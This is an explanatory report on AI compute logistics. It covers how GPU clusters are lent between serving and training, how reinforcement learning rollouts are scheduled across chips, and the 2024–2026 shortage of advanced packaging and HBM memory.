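| Valve (Liu and colleagues) | 8,054 GPUs in production at Tencent | The same GPUs without deferrable work | GPUs spend a further 34.6% of their time on deferrable work, which replaces 2,170 GPUs |
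| ModelLess, simulation (Shi and colleagues) | One week of requests to 1,100 GPUs at Ant Group | A cold start of 240 seconds | 48% of GPU time is available to lend, compared with 8% |
| ModelLess, live test (Shi and colleagues) | One server with eight GPUs, four hours per method | Aborting the borrower's requests and starting them again | 22% more output for the same borrowed time |
| Aegaeon (Tom's Hardware) | Beta test over several months at Alibaba | Separate GPUs for each model | 213 GPUs do the work of 1,192 |

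These results measure different things, so the percentages don't rank the systems.

Lyra's data come from 2020, when ByteDance trained mostly on Nvidia's V100 and served on the much weaker T4. The serving cluster was 95% busy at its peak and 42% busy at its quietest, so many of its GPUs could be lent to training at quiet times. But the gains in the table also come from letting jobs change size while they run. With lending alone, the average wait fell only to 37 minutes. In a test on 64 real GPUs, Lyra reduced the average time to finish a job by a factor of only 1.22, compared with 1.48 in the simulation.

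Valve avoids moving machines by running an urgent model and a deferrable one on the same chip. When a user's request arrives, Valve closes the channel through which the deferrable model sends work to the chip. The chip saves the state of that work and switches in less than a millisecond. Valve resumes the deferrable work only after the urgent model has been idle for twice the longest normal pause between tokens, so each request interrupts it at most once. If the urgent model needs more memory, Valve takes it from the deferrable model's key-value cache, and the deferrable model later recomputes what it lost.

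The best evidence that this kind of sharing works at scale is Valve's production data, measured over one week on thousands of chips in a system that Tencent had been running for more than three months. Valve saved 2,170 chips, fewer than the 2,787 that 34.6% of 8,054 would give, presumably because deferrable work runs more slowly on leftover memory. The delay figures come from a test cluster, where Liu and colleagues replayed ten pairs of workloads. The first token took less than 5% longer to arrive, and each later token took less than 2% longer.

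Valve's deferrable work is inference, such as processing documents in bulk or generating data for training. *Berth* (Khodabandehlou, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested training next to live serving. Its software holds back training whenever a request needs the chip. Across 31 test scenarios, 95.8% of requests met their time limits, compared with 97.9% when the serving program had the chip to itself. Training also ran 2.7 to 3.5 times as fast as under the alternatives that protected requests best. Many of these tests used small models, such as an image classifier. Training a large language model takes so much memory that the job would rarely fit on a chip beside another model.

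ModelLess lends the borrower all the memory on a group of chips, then takes all of it back. Ant Group developed it for models that receive few requests, on Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The 48% in the table assumes the operator knows the best idle threshold for each model in advance. With a single threshold of 60 seconds for all models, and after subtracting the time lost in switching, the figure is 38%, or 417 of the 1,100 chips. The 38% is still an upper bound, because the simulation assumes that all copies of a model are idle at the same time and that there is always other work to run on the lent chips.

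The median idle period in the simulation lasted 62 seconds, but periods of more than an hour made up 59% of the idle time. A workload that borrows this time therefore gets most of it in long stretches and still has to give up each chip about 99 times a day. ModelLess can save a half-finished answer by copying its key-value cache to ordinary memory, then continue later from the same token. In the live test, this produced the 22% gain over starting again.

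In the live test, this also delayed some responses. The median wait for the first token was 176 milliseconds, almost the same as with the other method, but about 12% of requests waited more than two seconds and the slowest 1% waited at least ten. That may be acceptable for a rarely used model, but probably not for a busy chatbot. Shi and colleagues ran each method only once, and the borrower was again doing inference. They also designed ModelLess to run the part of reinforcement learning in which a model generates practice answers, but they haven't yet tested that part from end to end. *ROSE* (2026) places the same kind of work on serving chips.

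A cloud company that offers hundreds of models has to keep each one ready, even if hardly anyone uses it. Aegaeon takes a different approach to the idle chips this creates, letting one GPU serve several models and switch between them from one token to the next. Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba Cloud says it cut Nvidia AI GPU use by 82%* reports that Aegaeon was tested in Model Studio, Alibaba's marketplace for models. Alibaba Cloud says it has since deployed the core technology there.

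The 82% saving applies only to rarely used models. Alibaba had set aside 17.7% of its GPUs for models that received 1.35% of requests, so the saving comes to about 14.5% of the fleet. Popular models already keep their chips busy and gain little from pooling. The chips Aegaeon frees are available all day, though, so a company can use them for training without returning them to serving every morning.

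### How far this goes at the largest labs

The largest American developers have hundreds of times as many chips as DeepSeek's peak of 2,224, and they haven't published comparable counts. A reader's comment on the newsletter ChinaTalk gives one reason to think they move little compute between serving and training from hour to hour. Replying to a suggestion that labs might run experiments at night, when fewer people use ChatGPT, the reader wrote that each research team has a compute budget fixed in advance and always queues enough experiments to keep its chips fully used. This is weak evidence because the reader cites no support, but the practice is plausible for companies that are short of chips.

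If research chips are always busy, that mainly limits movement from research to serving, because moving a chip to serve users would delay an experiment. A long queue of experiments makes lending in the other direction more useful, because there is always a job ready for a serving machine that becomes idle at night.

If OpenAI set aside 40% of its estimated 1.74 million H100-equivalents for serving at the end of 2025, and its demand varied over the day as much as DeepSeek's, lending idle serving machines to research would free the equivalent of 128,000 H100s running around the clock. That would add about 12% to its research compute. The real gain is probably smaller, because OpenAI has users in every time zone, so its demand should vary less over a day, and because some idle capacity has to stay in reserve for surges.

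Servers borrowed for part of the day are harder to use in large training runs. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes training clusters at companies such as Google, Meta and xAI with tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The chips in such a run exchange results after every step, so losing one server can stop all of them. If a run on 10,000 chips stops for 63 seconds, it loses 175 chip-hours, while borrowing one eight-chip server for 12 hours adds only 96. Borrowing a single server is therefore not worthwhile if returning it interrupts the run. Borrowing 820 chips for the same 12 hours adds 9,840 chip-hours, far more than one planned interruption would lose.

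Such a block would also have to be in the same data center as the training job, because training needs fast links between servers. Lyra lends only within one data center for this reason. Changing the number of chips can affect how well a model learns, since developers tune settings such as the batch size to the number of workers. Lyra therefore resized only jobs known to tolerate it, which made up about 5% of all jobs but used 36% of the training cluster's resources.

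Developers could still lend serving machines for smaller jobs. Final training runs used only a minority of research compute in the earlier estimates. Some of the remaining experiments are also very large, but many need only a few servers. Developers can also split evaluations and synthetic data generation into independent pieces.

Mixing chip types in a fleet also makes it harder to move machines between serving and training. At ByteDance, only 21% of training jobs could run on any type of chip, and jobs that used two types at once reached at most 70% of their ideal speed. In a simulation where every job could change size and use any mix of chips without losing speed, the average wait was 19 minutes, compared with 34 under the actual restrictions. DeepSeek's fleet of H800s doesn't have this problem. A developer that uses Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips, as Anthropic does, needs a version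 of its software for each, and chips built only for inference can't be switched to training.

After a successful launch, a developer may want to move compute from research to users. The steps are the same in reverse: save the training jobs, stop them and load the new model. A cold start takes four to five minutes, so the switch itself is quick, and the main drawback is the delay to research. Renting more chips avoids that delay but costs money. Anthropic made expensive short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026. It may have preferred to pay extra rather than take chips from its researchers, or it may have done both and still needed more. Its accounts combine research and serving, so they can't be used to tell which.

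## Reinforcement learning: training made mostly of inference

A serving machine usually has to do a different kind of work when it joins a training run, but in reinforcement learning the work can stay almost the same. The model in training writes answers to practice problems, much as it would for users, and then learns from how well they score. Generating these answers, called rollouts, is therefore both inference and training. The term also covers any actions the model takes along the way, such as running code.

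### One step of the loop

A reinforcement learning run repeats the same few stages hundreds or thousands of times. *Seer* (Qin, He and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for Kimi-K2, a roughly trillion-parameter model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

1. Generate. Machines that hold the current model receive a batch of prompts and write several answers to each. Kimi-K2 wrote eight answers to each of 800 prompts. They averaged 38,959 tokens, so one step produced about 250 million tokens.
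2. Score. A grader gives each answer a number. It can check a math result against the known solution, run tests on a piece of code, or ask another model to judge an open-ended answer.
3. Compare. The most widely used method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), scores each answer relative to the other answers to the same prompt. If two of eight answers are correct and earn 1 point each, the average is 0.25, so a correct answer is 0.75 above it and a wrong one 0.25 below. If all eight earn the same score, the model learns nothing from that prompt.
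4. Update. The trainer, the program that changes the weights, makes the tokens in above-average answers more likely and those in below-average answers less likely. The answers are complete by now, so the trainer can process all their tokens in parallel, as in pretraining.
5. Return the weights. The trainer sends the new weights to the generating machines, and the next step begins.

### How much of the time goes to generation

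Qin and colleagues timed these stages for several models. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did the same in *RollPacker*, which describes a system from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. He, Li and colleagues (2025) did too in *History Rhymes*, which draws on training at ByteDance.

| Measured by | Model and chips | Longest answer allowed | Share of time spent generating |
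|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | Kimi-K2, 256 H800s | 98,304 tokens | 87% |
| Qin and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-72B (72 billion parameters), 128 H800s | 40,960 tokens | 63% |
| Gao and colleagues | 14 billion parameters, 32 H800s | 16,000 tokens | 66–72% |
| He and colleagues | 32 billion parameters | 16,000 tokens | 84–91% |

The share of time spent on generation tends to rise with the length of the answers. When He and colleagues allowed answers of 32,000 tokens or more, generation took over 95% of the time. Answers also get longer as a model learns to reason. In one of their runs, the average length grew from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens in 320 steps. *TAILROLL* (2026), from November, reports a more recent and somewhat lower share of 50–76%.

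In FLOP, the balance is the other way round. Suppose that the example model with 100 billion active parameters generates 5 trillion rollout tokens, and that the trainer uses each of them once:

- generation: 2 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10¹² = 10²⁴ FLOP
- learning: 6 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10¹² = 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Together they total a third of the FLOP in the example pretraining run, and legal compute thresholds may or may not count the generation part. This RL run would be large, taking 20,000 steps at Kimi-K2's 250 million tokens per step.

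Generation can still take most of the chip time because it uses the chips less efficiently. If learning runs at 40% utilization, it takes about 1.05 million H100-hours. The time for generation depends heavily on its own utilization:

| Utilization during generation | H100-hours for generation | Generation's share of chip time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 million | 57% |
| 5% | 2.8 million | 73% |
| 2% | 7.0 million | 87% |

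If Kimi-K2's trainer also reached 40% utilization and used every token once, the times for Kimi-K2 would imply that generation ran at about 1.5% utilization, which is very low even for decode.

### Why uneven answers leave chips idle

Rollouts are slow partly because decoding depends on memory speed, which *SortedRL* (2026) names as the main limit on them. The paper puts one round at 15–20 minutes for a 32-billion-parameter model. The other reason is specific to reinforcement learning. In its simplest form, the trainer waits for every answer in the batch, and a few answers are far longer than the rest.

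Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DORA*, a system from the Chinese company Meituan, recorded a step in which the longest answer had 30,720 tokens and the average had 3,536. At an assumed 50 tokens a second, the average answer takes 71 seconds and the longest takes over ten minutes. The share of generating capacity left empty is:

1 − average length / longest length = 1 − 3,536 / 30,720 = 88%

This formula counts places for answers, not chips, so a chip still working on one long answer counts as mostly empty even though it is busy reading memory. Measurements of the chips themselves give lower figures. *TAILROLL* found that inference programs sat idle for 17–57% of the generation phase, depending on the workload. In a run on 64 GPUs, He and colleagues found that the first GPU to finish was idle for about 76% of it.

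Adding chips barely speeds up the last few answers, because each token depends on the one before it. *BatchGen* (2026) describes a typical setting in which 16 GPUs start generating 256 answers. The last eight or fewer, each over 40,000 tokens long, take up 30–80% of the generation time. Spreading these answers over the idle GPUs and using lower-precision arithmetic shortened generation by only 5–10%.

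Dropping the long answers would be faster, but the model would then learn mostly from problems it can solve quickly. Hu and colleagues found that the easiest problems had the shortest answers and the least variation in score, so these problems gave the model the least to learn from.

### One set of chips or two

In a shared layout, all the chips generate answers, then all switch to updating the weights, then switch back. The answers always come from the newest weights, which keeps the method simple and makes the results easier to reproduce. But every chip has to be suitable for training, and many sit idle while the last answers finish.

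In a separate layout, one set of chips generates continuously while another updates the model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as the common solution. If the operator sizes the sets poorly, one has to wait for the other. Generation doesn't always need the larger set. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026), which trains a model to operate a desktop computer, uses 24 GPUs for training and eight for inference. The practice desktops run on 70 ordinary servers, and the model probably spends much of its time waiting for them.

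Using separate chips for training and for writing answers creates a lag. While the trainer is producing version 11 of the model, the other machines are still writing answers with version 10 or older, so the trainer learns from the answers of an earlier model. Engineers measure this lag, or staleness, as the number of versions between the model that wrote a token and the model that learns from it. *KnitTrans* (Xiao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) compared two widely used systems with the same settings for controlling staleness. The one with separate chips had an average lag about one step longer, and its model earned lower rewards.

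Developers limit the lag, or the harm it does, in several ways:

- Set a maximum. *Mage-VL-Cowork* allows a lag of three updates. A system called AReaL limits how far generation can run ahead and trains on the oldest answers first.
- Reject old answers. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the lag that builds up while the model is writing from the lag that builds up while a finished answer waits for the trainer. Its software filters the waiting answers by staleness and by how many there are.
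- Replace the weights in the middle of an answer. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this method for a coding model with 1.04 trillion parameters. The later tokens come from a newer model, but a single answer then mixes several versions. Changing the weights also makes the key-value cache out of date, and recomputing it for a long answer is expensive.
- Start training sooner. Xiao and colleagues let the trainer begin with a small part of the batch as soon as it is ready. This removed up to 93% of the extra lag that separate chips cause.

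The update rule also limits the damage. For each token, the trainer computes a ratio r, the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. With A for how far the answer scored above or below average, the token contributes:

the smaller of r × A and clip(r) × A

Here clip(r) keeps the ratio within a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. Once the current model is 20% more likely to produce a token from a good answer than the model that generated it, that token has no further effect on the weights. Lag moves r away from 1 before the update begins, so more tokens reach the limit.

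It is still unclear how much the lag harms learning. *GAC* (2026) warns that a large lag destabilizes methods like GRPO. Hu and colleagues got almost the same rewards over 100 steps with a lag of up to three versions as with none. They also argue that stale answers are just as good as fresh ones, because the two are correct equally often on problems of equal difficulty. That argument is weak because they define difficulty by how often the answers were correct, so the rates within each group have to be similar. The reward curves are better evidence, but 100 steps is short for a training run.

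### What each layout has gained

Gao and colleagues kept the shared layout and changed the order of the work. Their system starts 25% more prompts than it needs, with 25% more answers to each, and keeps the first ones to finish. It puts the unfinished prompts in a queue and, once there are enough, runs a long round in which every answer can finish. Training models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on up to 128 H800s was 2.03 to 2.56 times as fast as with veRL, a widely used open-source system. Part of the speedup comes from better scheduling of the other stages.

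The method changes the order in which the model sees the prompts and, in the short rounds, discards the slowest fifth of the answers to each prompt. Discarding them could favor short answers, so the paper's claim that only the order changes isn't quite right. The accuracy curves were still nearly identical.

Hu and colleagues used separate chips and kept several versions of the model running at once. A long answer continues on the version that started it, while new prompts go to the latest version. As the old versions run out of work, the software moves their machines to the latest one and carries over the key-value caches of any unfinished answers. In a test on a much larger model, generation without this rebalancing took 2.3 times as long as in an ordinary system that waits for every answer.

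On 128 H800s with a 32-billion-parameter model, the full system processed 2.12 times as many tokens per second as the ordinary one, but only 1.11 times as many as a shared layout that pauses long answers and finishes them in a later step. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from not waiting for the longest answers, which doesn't require separate chips. Hu and colleagues chose a stage of training where answer lengths varied widely, to stress the system, so the gain could be smaller at other stages.

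Meituan has since used the system on 4,096 accelerators for a model with over 500 billion parameters. Generation was 3.6 times as fast on math and up to 6.2 times as fast on agent tasks, but these figures exclude the time for updates.

### Where the generating machines can be

The strongest reason to generate answers and update weights on separate chips may be that the two sets of chips don't have to be alike or close together. The machines that update the weights need fast links to one another. Each group of generating chips that holds a copy of the model can work without the others. It needs only prompts and new weights, and it sends back finished answers.

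Rollouts can therefore run on serving chips. Liu and colleagues count them as part of the inference work on production clusters such as Tencent's, where they tend to arrive in large periodic batches. Rollouts also suit capacity lending, because an operator who takes back a machine interrupts only the answers on it, not the whole run. Older chips can generate rollouts too, if they have enough memory. But slower chips take longer to finish an answer, so their answers are more out of date when they arrive, and a run that limits this lag can't use chips that are too slow.

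Size is another constraint. In the tests by Qin and colleagues, one copy of Kimi-K2 took up 32 H800s, which need fast links to each other. The answers can also carry extra data. Some systems record which blocks of a mixture-of-experts model handled each token, and Xiao and colleagues report that such data typically takes up tens to thousands of times as much space as the tokens.

The American company Prime Intellect tested how far apart the machines can be. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes two weeks of reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter model. Volunteers around the world generated the answers on whatever hardware they had, while one trusted cluster updated the weights. Validators checked samples of the answers to make sure the volunteers had used the right model.

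Sending 62 gigabytes of weights to all the volunteers took 14 minutes on average, or about 590 megabits a second, which a good commercial internet connection can reach. In the main run, the trainer had enough checked answers for a batch about 29 minutes later. Those 43 minutes are about the length of two training steps, so a lag of two steps was enough to keep the trainer busy almost all the time. In a separate test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, lags of up to four steps did not reduce the rewards.

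The volunteers' machines did about 4.5 times as many FLOP as the training cluster. With the formulas above, that would mean about 13 generated tokens for every token the trainer used, partly because the software discarded every prompt whose answers all earned the same score and kept generating until the batch was full. Generation takes more FLOP than learning once the trainer uses fewer than a third of the generated tokens, and harder problems lower that share because the model rarely solves them.

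INTELLECT-2 showed that most of the computation in such a run can take place on scattered, mixed hardware, though the updates stayed in one cluster. It is weak evidence that the method produces a better model. The starting model, QwQ-32B, had already been through reinforcement learning, and its score rose only from 76.6 to 78.8 on a 2024 math competition and from 66.1 to 67.8 on a coding test. Its score for following instructions fell from 83.4 to 81.5. Prime Intellect used 512 Nvidia H200s for *INTELLECT-3*, a model with 106 billion parameters, according to Sacra's *Prime Intellect*. That run doesn't show whether volunteers' machines could handle a larger model.

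Cursor's run is better evidence for large models, although less detail has been published about it. Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think* quotes Federico Cassano as writing that the run used "3 (sometimes 4) different clusters around the world". At one byte per parameter, the model's weights take up about a terabyte, which would take almost four hours to send at INTELLECT-2's speed. Fireworks AI, which supplied the system and sells this kind of service, sends only the changes to the weights, and each site uses them to rebuild the full weights.

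The updates still need a training cluster, but it can be fairly small. In the 5-trillion-token example, 1,000 H100s could handle all the updates in about 44 days. At 5% utilization, generation would need another 2,700 H100s for the same period. Those could be spread over many sites, where they would look much like serving machines from the outside.

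## The packaging and memory shortage of 2024 to 2026

A company can get more work out of the chips it has by lending machines and scheduling rollouts well, but getting more chips has been difficult since 2024 because advanced packaging, high-bandwidth memory and advanced silicon wafers have been in short supply. Packaging was the scarcest of the three in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory became scarcer during 2025. Memory still appears to be the scarcest in late 2026, with wafers close behind, although some analysts and executives disagree.

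### How packaging joins processor and memory

Nvidia's B300, a chip from its Blackwell generation, has two processor dies (pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) and eight stacks of memory. TSMC's CoWoS process joins them in four steps:

1. TSMC makes the thin layer of wiring, called an interposer, on a separate wafer.
2. Machines place tested processor dies and memory stacks side by side on the interposer and bond them to it with tiny bumps of solder.
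3. TSMC cuts the wafer into packages and mounts each one on a substrate, a larger board with contacts spaced widely enough for an ordinary circuit board.
4. Each package goes through final tests. If it fails, the processor and memory inside are lost too.

Epoch AI estimates that packaging, assembly and testing take about eight weeks. With the older version of the packaging process, 95–99% of packages work. Blackwell chips use a newer version, CoWoS-L. A smaller share of its packages worked until late 2024, when a change to the masks, the stencils for the circuits, largely solved the problem.

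TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, but analysts estimate it was 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000–40,000 a year later and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. By these estimates, capacity more than doubled in 2024 and almost doubled again in 2025. A factory for advanced chips takes two to four years to build. TSMC could add packaging capacity faster, partly because packaging doesn't need the finest lithography.

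Some of this growth has gone into making larger packages, fewer of which fit on a wafer. TSMC now mass-produces packages five times as large as the biggest area a lithography machine can print at once, and is developing versions nine and fourteen times as large, according to 张's report on the company's October 2026 earnings call, *台积电法说会*. TSMC also needs other companies to supply enough substrates.

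### How HBM is stacked

Ordinary working memory, or DRAM, usually comes as separate chips on a flat board. To make HBM, a manufacturer grinds DRAM dies very thin, runs metal channels vertically through them and stacks them on a base die that exchanges data with the processor. Each of the B300's eight stacks has 12 memory dies and holds 36 gigabytes, for a total of 288 gigabytes. A stack has 1,024 data connections, compared with 64 on a standard memory module, so it transfers data much faster.

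HBM takes three to four times as many memory wafers per gigabyte as standard DRAM, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips*, a May 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. HBM's vertical channels and extra circuits take up space on each die, so fewer gigabytes fit on a wafer. Stacking adds to the losses because every layer must work for the stack to work. If each of 12 layers has a 98% chance of working, only about 78% of stacks work.

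HBM and ordinary DRAM are made in the same factories, so making more HBM leaves less capacity for ordinary DRAM. The wafer capacity used for the HBM in one B300 could have produced about 860 to 1,150 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, enough for 54 to 72 laptops with 16 gigabytes each.

### From packaging to memory

Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's packaging and HBM went to Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest American designers of AI chips.

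| Quarter | Share of CoWoS capacity | Share of HBM, by value |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| January–March 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| October–December 2025 | 84% | 97% |

At the end of 2024, the four designers were using almost all of TSMC's packaging capacity, so they could make more chips only as fast as TSMC expanded. More than a third of the HBM was going elsewhere, much of it probably to Chinese companies, which were stockpiling before American export controls took effect that December. A year later, HBM had replaced packaging as the main limit on production. TSMC had expanded packaging, sales of HBM to China had collapsed, and the designers had moved to chips with much more memory.

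These estimates are less certain for single quarters than for whole years. Epoch AI estimated quarterly packaging capacity by drawing a straight line between year-end figures, and the 97% figure for HBM depends on assumptions about Nvidia's inventory. The annual figures agree well with outside estimates. For 2025, Epoch AI puts Nvidia's share of HBM at 69%, and the market research firm TrendForce puts it at 68%.

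Advanced wafers were a milder constraint in these two years. Phones, computers and network equipment used most of them, so an AI chip designer could get more by outbidding other customers. CNAS found that electrical power for data centers, rather than chips, was the most common limit on AI companies' growth in 2024 and 2025.

### From wafers to finished chips

Epoch AI's method can show which input would have run out first if all of the world's supply had gone into B300s in the last quarter of 2025. It uses three formulas:

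- chips from processor wafers = wafers × chips per wafer × die yield × packaging yield
- chips from CoWoS wafers = wafers × packages per wafer × packaging yield
- chips from HBM = gigabytes × packaging yield ÷ gigabytes per chip

A wafer holds about 62 dies of the B300's size, enough for 31 chips, and a CoWoS wafer holds about 16 of its packages. The example assumes that 70% of dies and 94% of packages work and that HBM costs $15 per gigabyte. Epoch AI measures HBM supply in dollars, so converting it to gigabytes requires a price.

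| Input | Supply in the quarter | Needed per finished chip | Enough for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers (5-nanometer class) | 640,000 | 1/20 of a wafer | 13 million B300s |
| CoWoS wafers | About 200,000 | 1/15 of a wafer | 3.0 million B300s |
| HBM | $11.2 billion, or about 750 million gigabytes | 306 gigabytes, including losses | 2.4 million B300s |

Memory runs out first, but this depends on its price. Below about $12 per gigabyte, the same $11.2 billion would have bought enough memory for packaging to run out first. Packaging yield doesn't affect the order, because a failed package wastes dies, space on the CoWoS wafer and memory together.

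The same calculation gives the opposite result for the H100 a year earlier. That chip has one die and 80 gigabytes of memory, and about 29 of its packages fit on a CoWoS wafer. The supply of late 2024 included enough packaging for 3 million H100s and enough memory for 6 million, so packaging would have run out first.

The amount of memory on each CoWoS wafer explains much of the change. In order of release, a wafer of H100s carries about 2,300 gigabytes of HBM, a wafer of H200s about 4,100, and a wafer of B300s about 4,600. As designers replaced the H100, each wafer TSMC packaged needed up to twice as much HBM, and the number of wafers it could package also nearly doubled. But spending on HBM grew by only about half between the fourth quarter of 2024 and the fourth quarter of 2025.

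The table's figure of 13 million overstates the supply of processor wafers available, because other customers had already claimed most of them. Making 2.4 million B300s would take about 120,000 wafers, or 19% of the supply. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, uses 3-nanometer wafers, which are scarcer. Apple probably used more of those in 2025 than all four AI chip designers together.

### The tightest step in late 2026

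Prices and contracts suggest that memory is a bottleneck. On its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* in August 2026, Nvidia described "extreme pricing conditions in memory" and said it expected prices to rise further in 2027. It lowered its gross margin forecast from 75% to as little as 71% because of component costs. SK Hynix expects the shortage to last until 2030 and has signed long-term agreements for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity (Ganglani, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, 2026). SK Hynix's operating margin was about 80% in the third quarter, which suggests that buyers had few alternatives.

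CNAS quotes TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, as calling the company's wafer supply the bottleneck, and lists wafers and memory as the tightest steps. TSMC's 3-nanometer lines ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025 and at around 100% or more by the end of the year, partly because the company delayed maintenance. In October 2026, Wei said that the gap between supply and demand was still large and that he couldn't tell whether it would grow or shrink (郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). Wafers could plausibly become the tightest step in 2027, as Rubin replaces Blackwell.

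Other sources still point to packaging. In March, *Masters of the Supply Chain* (Bajarin, 2026) predicted that packaging capacity would fall 25–30% short of demand through 2027. By June, TrendForce expected the gap to narrow from about 20% at the start of 2026 to about 10% at the end. The later estimate fits better with TSMC's expansion, but it still implies a shortage, which affects some companies more than others. CNAS reports that analysts cut their forecast for Google's 2026 chip production from 4 million to 3 million because of limited CoWoS capacity.

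techsoda, in *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*, argues that the real constraint is certification. HBM has to pass tests with each new chip before Nvidia will buy it, so a memory maker can have spare capacity and still be unable to sell to Nvidia. This helps explain how orders divide among the three makers. SK Hynix reportedly got 60–70% of the orders for Rubin and Samsung 20–30%. It is a weaker explanation for the shortage as a whole, because Nvidia certified all three makers in June and memory has remained scarce.

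### How reservations decide who gets chips

Nvidia has taken a growing share of all three inputs, by Epoch AI's estimates:

| | Nvidia, 2024 | Nvidia, 2025 | All four designers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | 53% | 59% | 87% |
| HBM, by value | 46% | 69% | 90% |
| Advanced wafers | 5% | 7% | 10% |

In 2025, Google took about 13% of packaging and 8% of HBM, and AMD took about 9% of packaging and 7% of HBM. A separate Epoch AI estimate, based on different assumptions about timing and inventory, puts the four designers' combined share at over 90% of packaging and about 12% of wafers.

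Bajarin reports that Nvidia has secured about 650,000 CoWoS wafers for 2026, or roughly half of TSMC's output. The share depends on how fast TSMC expands. If capacity rises steadily from 70,000 wafers a month to 140,000 by the end of the year, Nvidia's share would be 52%. If capacity reaches only 100,000, as other analysts expected, it would be 64%.

Nvidia's commitments to suppliers have grown even faster, from $119 billion to $279 billion in a single quarter, mainly because of memory, according to Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q2 FY 2027*. By November they had reached $390 billion (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). Uko (2026) reports in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* that Nvidia is also paying six suppliers of substrates, packaging, testing and optical parts to expand, and has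 reserved the new capacity for 2027 and 2028.

Suppliers want these commitments because they have lost money by expanding too much before. During the pandemic, many customers ordered the same chips from several companies to make sure they got some. Manufacturers built factories to meet this demand, then found that part of it came from duplicate orders. The memory industry has had even worse cycles, which reduced the number of large producers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three. TSMC and the memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, just as demand from AI was starting to grow quickly.

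A buyer who pays in advance takes on some of the supplier's risk that demand will disappear, in exchange for a place in the queue. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and the EUV machines in them. Micron has sold at least $150 billion of memory in advance and Samsung has sold all its HBM for 2027, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *AI Ate the Memory Market* (Faisal, 2026). *RAMageddon is ready to rage on through 2030* (Schoon, 2026) also reports that SK Hynix has sold out through 2029. SK Hynix's long-term agreements cover only half its capacity, so some of the supply may be promised without such a contract.

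Late buyers can find that no capacity is left, even at a high price. TSMC reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more wafers, and it keeps some capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple, even when they pay less.

AI developers mostly compete for this supply indirectly, by renting computing power from cloud companies that bought chips early. A few go directly to the manufacturers. According to *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, OpenAI reportedly signed agreements in 2025 for up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, about 40% of world output. Because that figure is a maximum, the agreements may commit OpenAI to buying much less, but they can still influence how other buyers behave.

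### Higher prices and rationed services

GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026. CNAS found that an H100 cost more to rent in May than it had several years earlier, although older chips normally get cheaper as better ones arrive. At the 2024 price of $1.95 an hour, a 30% rise would add about $2.5 million to the $8 million example run from the first section. The parts shortage is only one cause, since rapidly growing use of AI would have pushed up prices anyway.

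Some DRAM prices rose more than 600% in 2025, and the price of flash memory, which stores data long-term, rose more than 300%. Cloud companies have absorbed part of these increases or passed it on to customers. The prices of some AI servers have risen by more than 15%, according to Futurum Group, and Meta plans to keep some older data centers running longer.

Phone and computer buyers are competing for the same memory wafers. In May, CNAS cited forecasts that the shortage and higher prices would shrink the world smartphone market by 13% and the PC market by 11% in 2026. Makers of game consoles and cars need the same chips, and companies are already passing the higher costs on to consumers, according to CSIS's *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*.

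AI companies have rationed their services too. Anthropic tightened usage limits on Claude during peak hours in early 2026. A company needs enough serving machines to meet peak demand, so limiting use at busy times saves more hardware than limiting it overall. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company was "supply constrained" even as it added capacity. Neither example shows how many users went without, and companies have other reasons to limit use, such as the cost of serving heavy users on fixed-price subscriptions.

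### How long the shortage could last

Several manufacturers expect the shortage to continue for years. In July, SK Hynix's chief executive predicted that 2027 would be the worst year (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). In August, Nvidia expected supply to limit its sales at least until January 2028. It forecast revenue growth of about 70% for the year to that date, while its customers' forecasts pointed to a doubling. On those figures, Nvidia could meet about 85% of demand. Shilov reports that Nvidia had raised its forecast by November, so the gap may have narrowed, unless customers raised their forecasts too.

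These companies benefit when buyers expect supply to stay tight, because that expectation encourages buyers to sign long contracts at high prices. SK Hynix's chief executive made his July forecast on the day the company listed its shares on Nasdaq. Customers' forecasts could also include duplicate orders, as they did after the pandemic. The prepayments are better evidence because buyers have put their own money at risk, but they still reflect buyers' expectations, which have been wrong before.

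Manufacturers plan to add much more capacity. TSMC plans 13 plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next few years, and five or six abroad. In October it announced an additional 3-nanometer plant, where it expects to start mass production in the first half of 2028. SK Hynix plans to spend at least $30 billion on capacity in 2026, up from about $23 billion in 2025.

If AI spending slows as these factories open, the shortage could turn into a glut. Howell (2026) raises this risk for memory in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*. Investors seem to take it seriously. By late October, SK Hynix's shares had fallen by just over half from their mid-year peak, despite record profits. Some investors worried that delays in building data centers would hold back AI spending, since a company has less reason to buy more chips if it lacks a building or power supply for the chips it already has.

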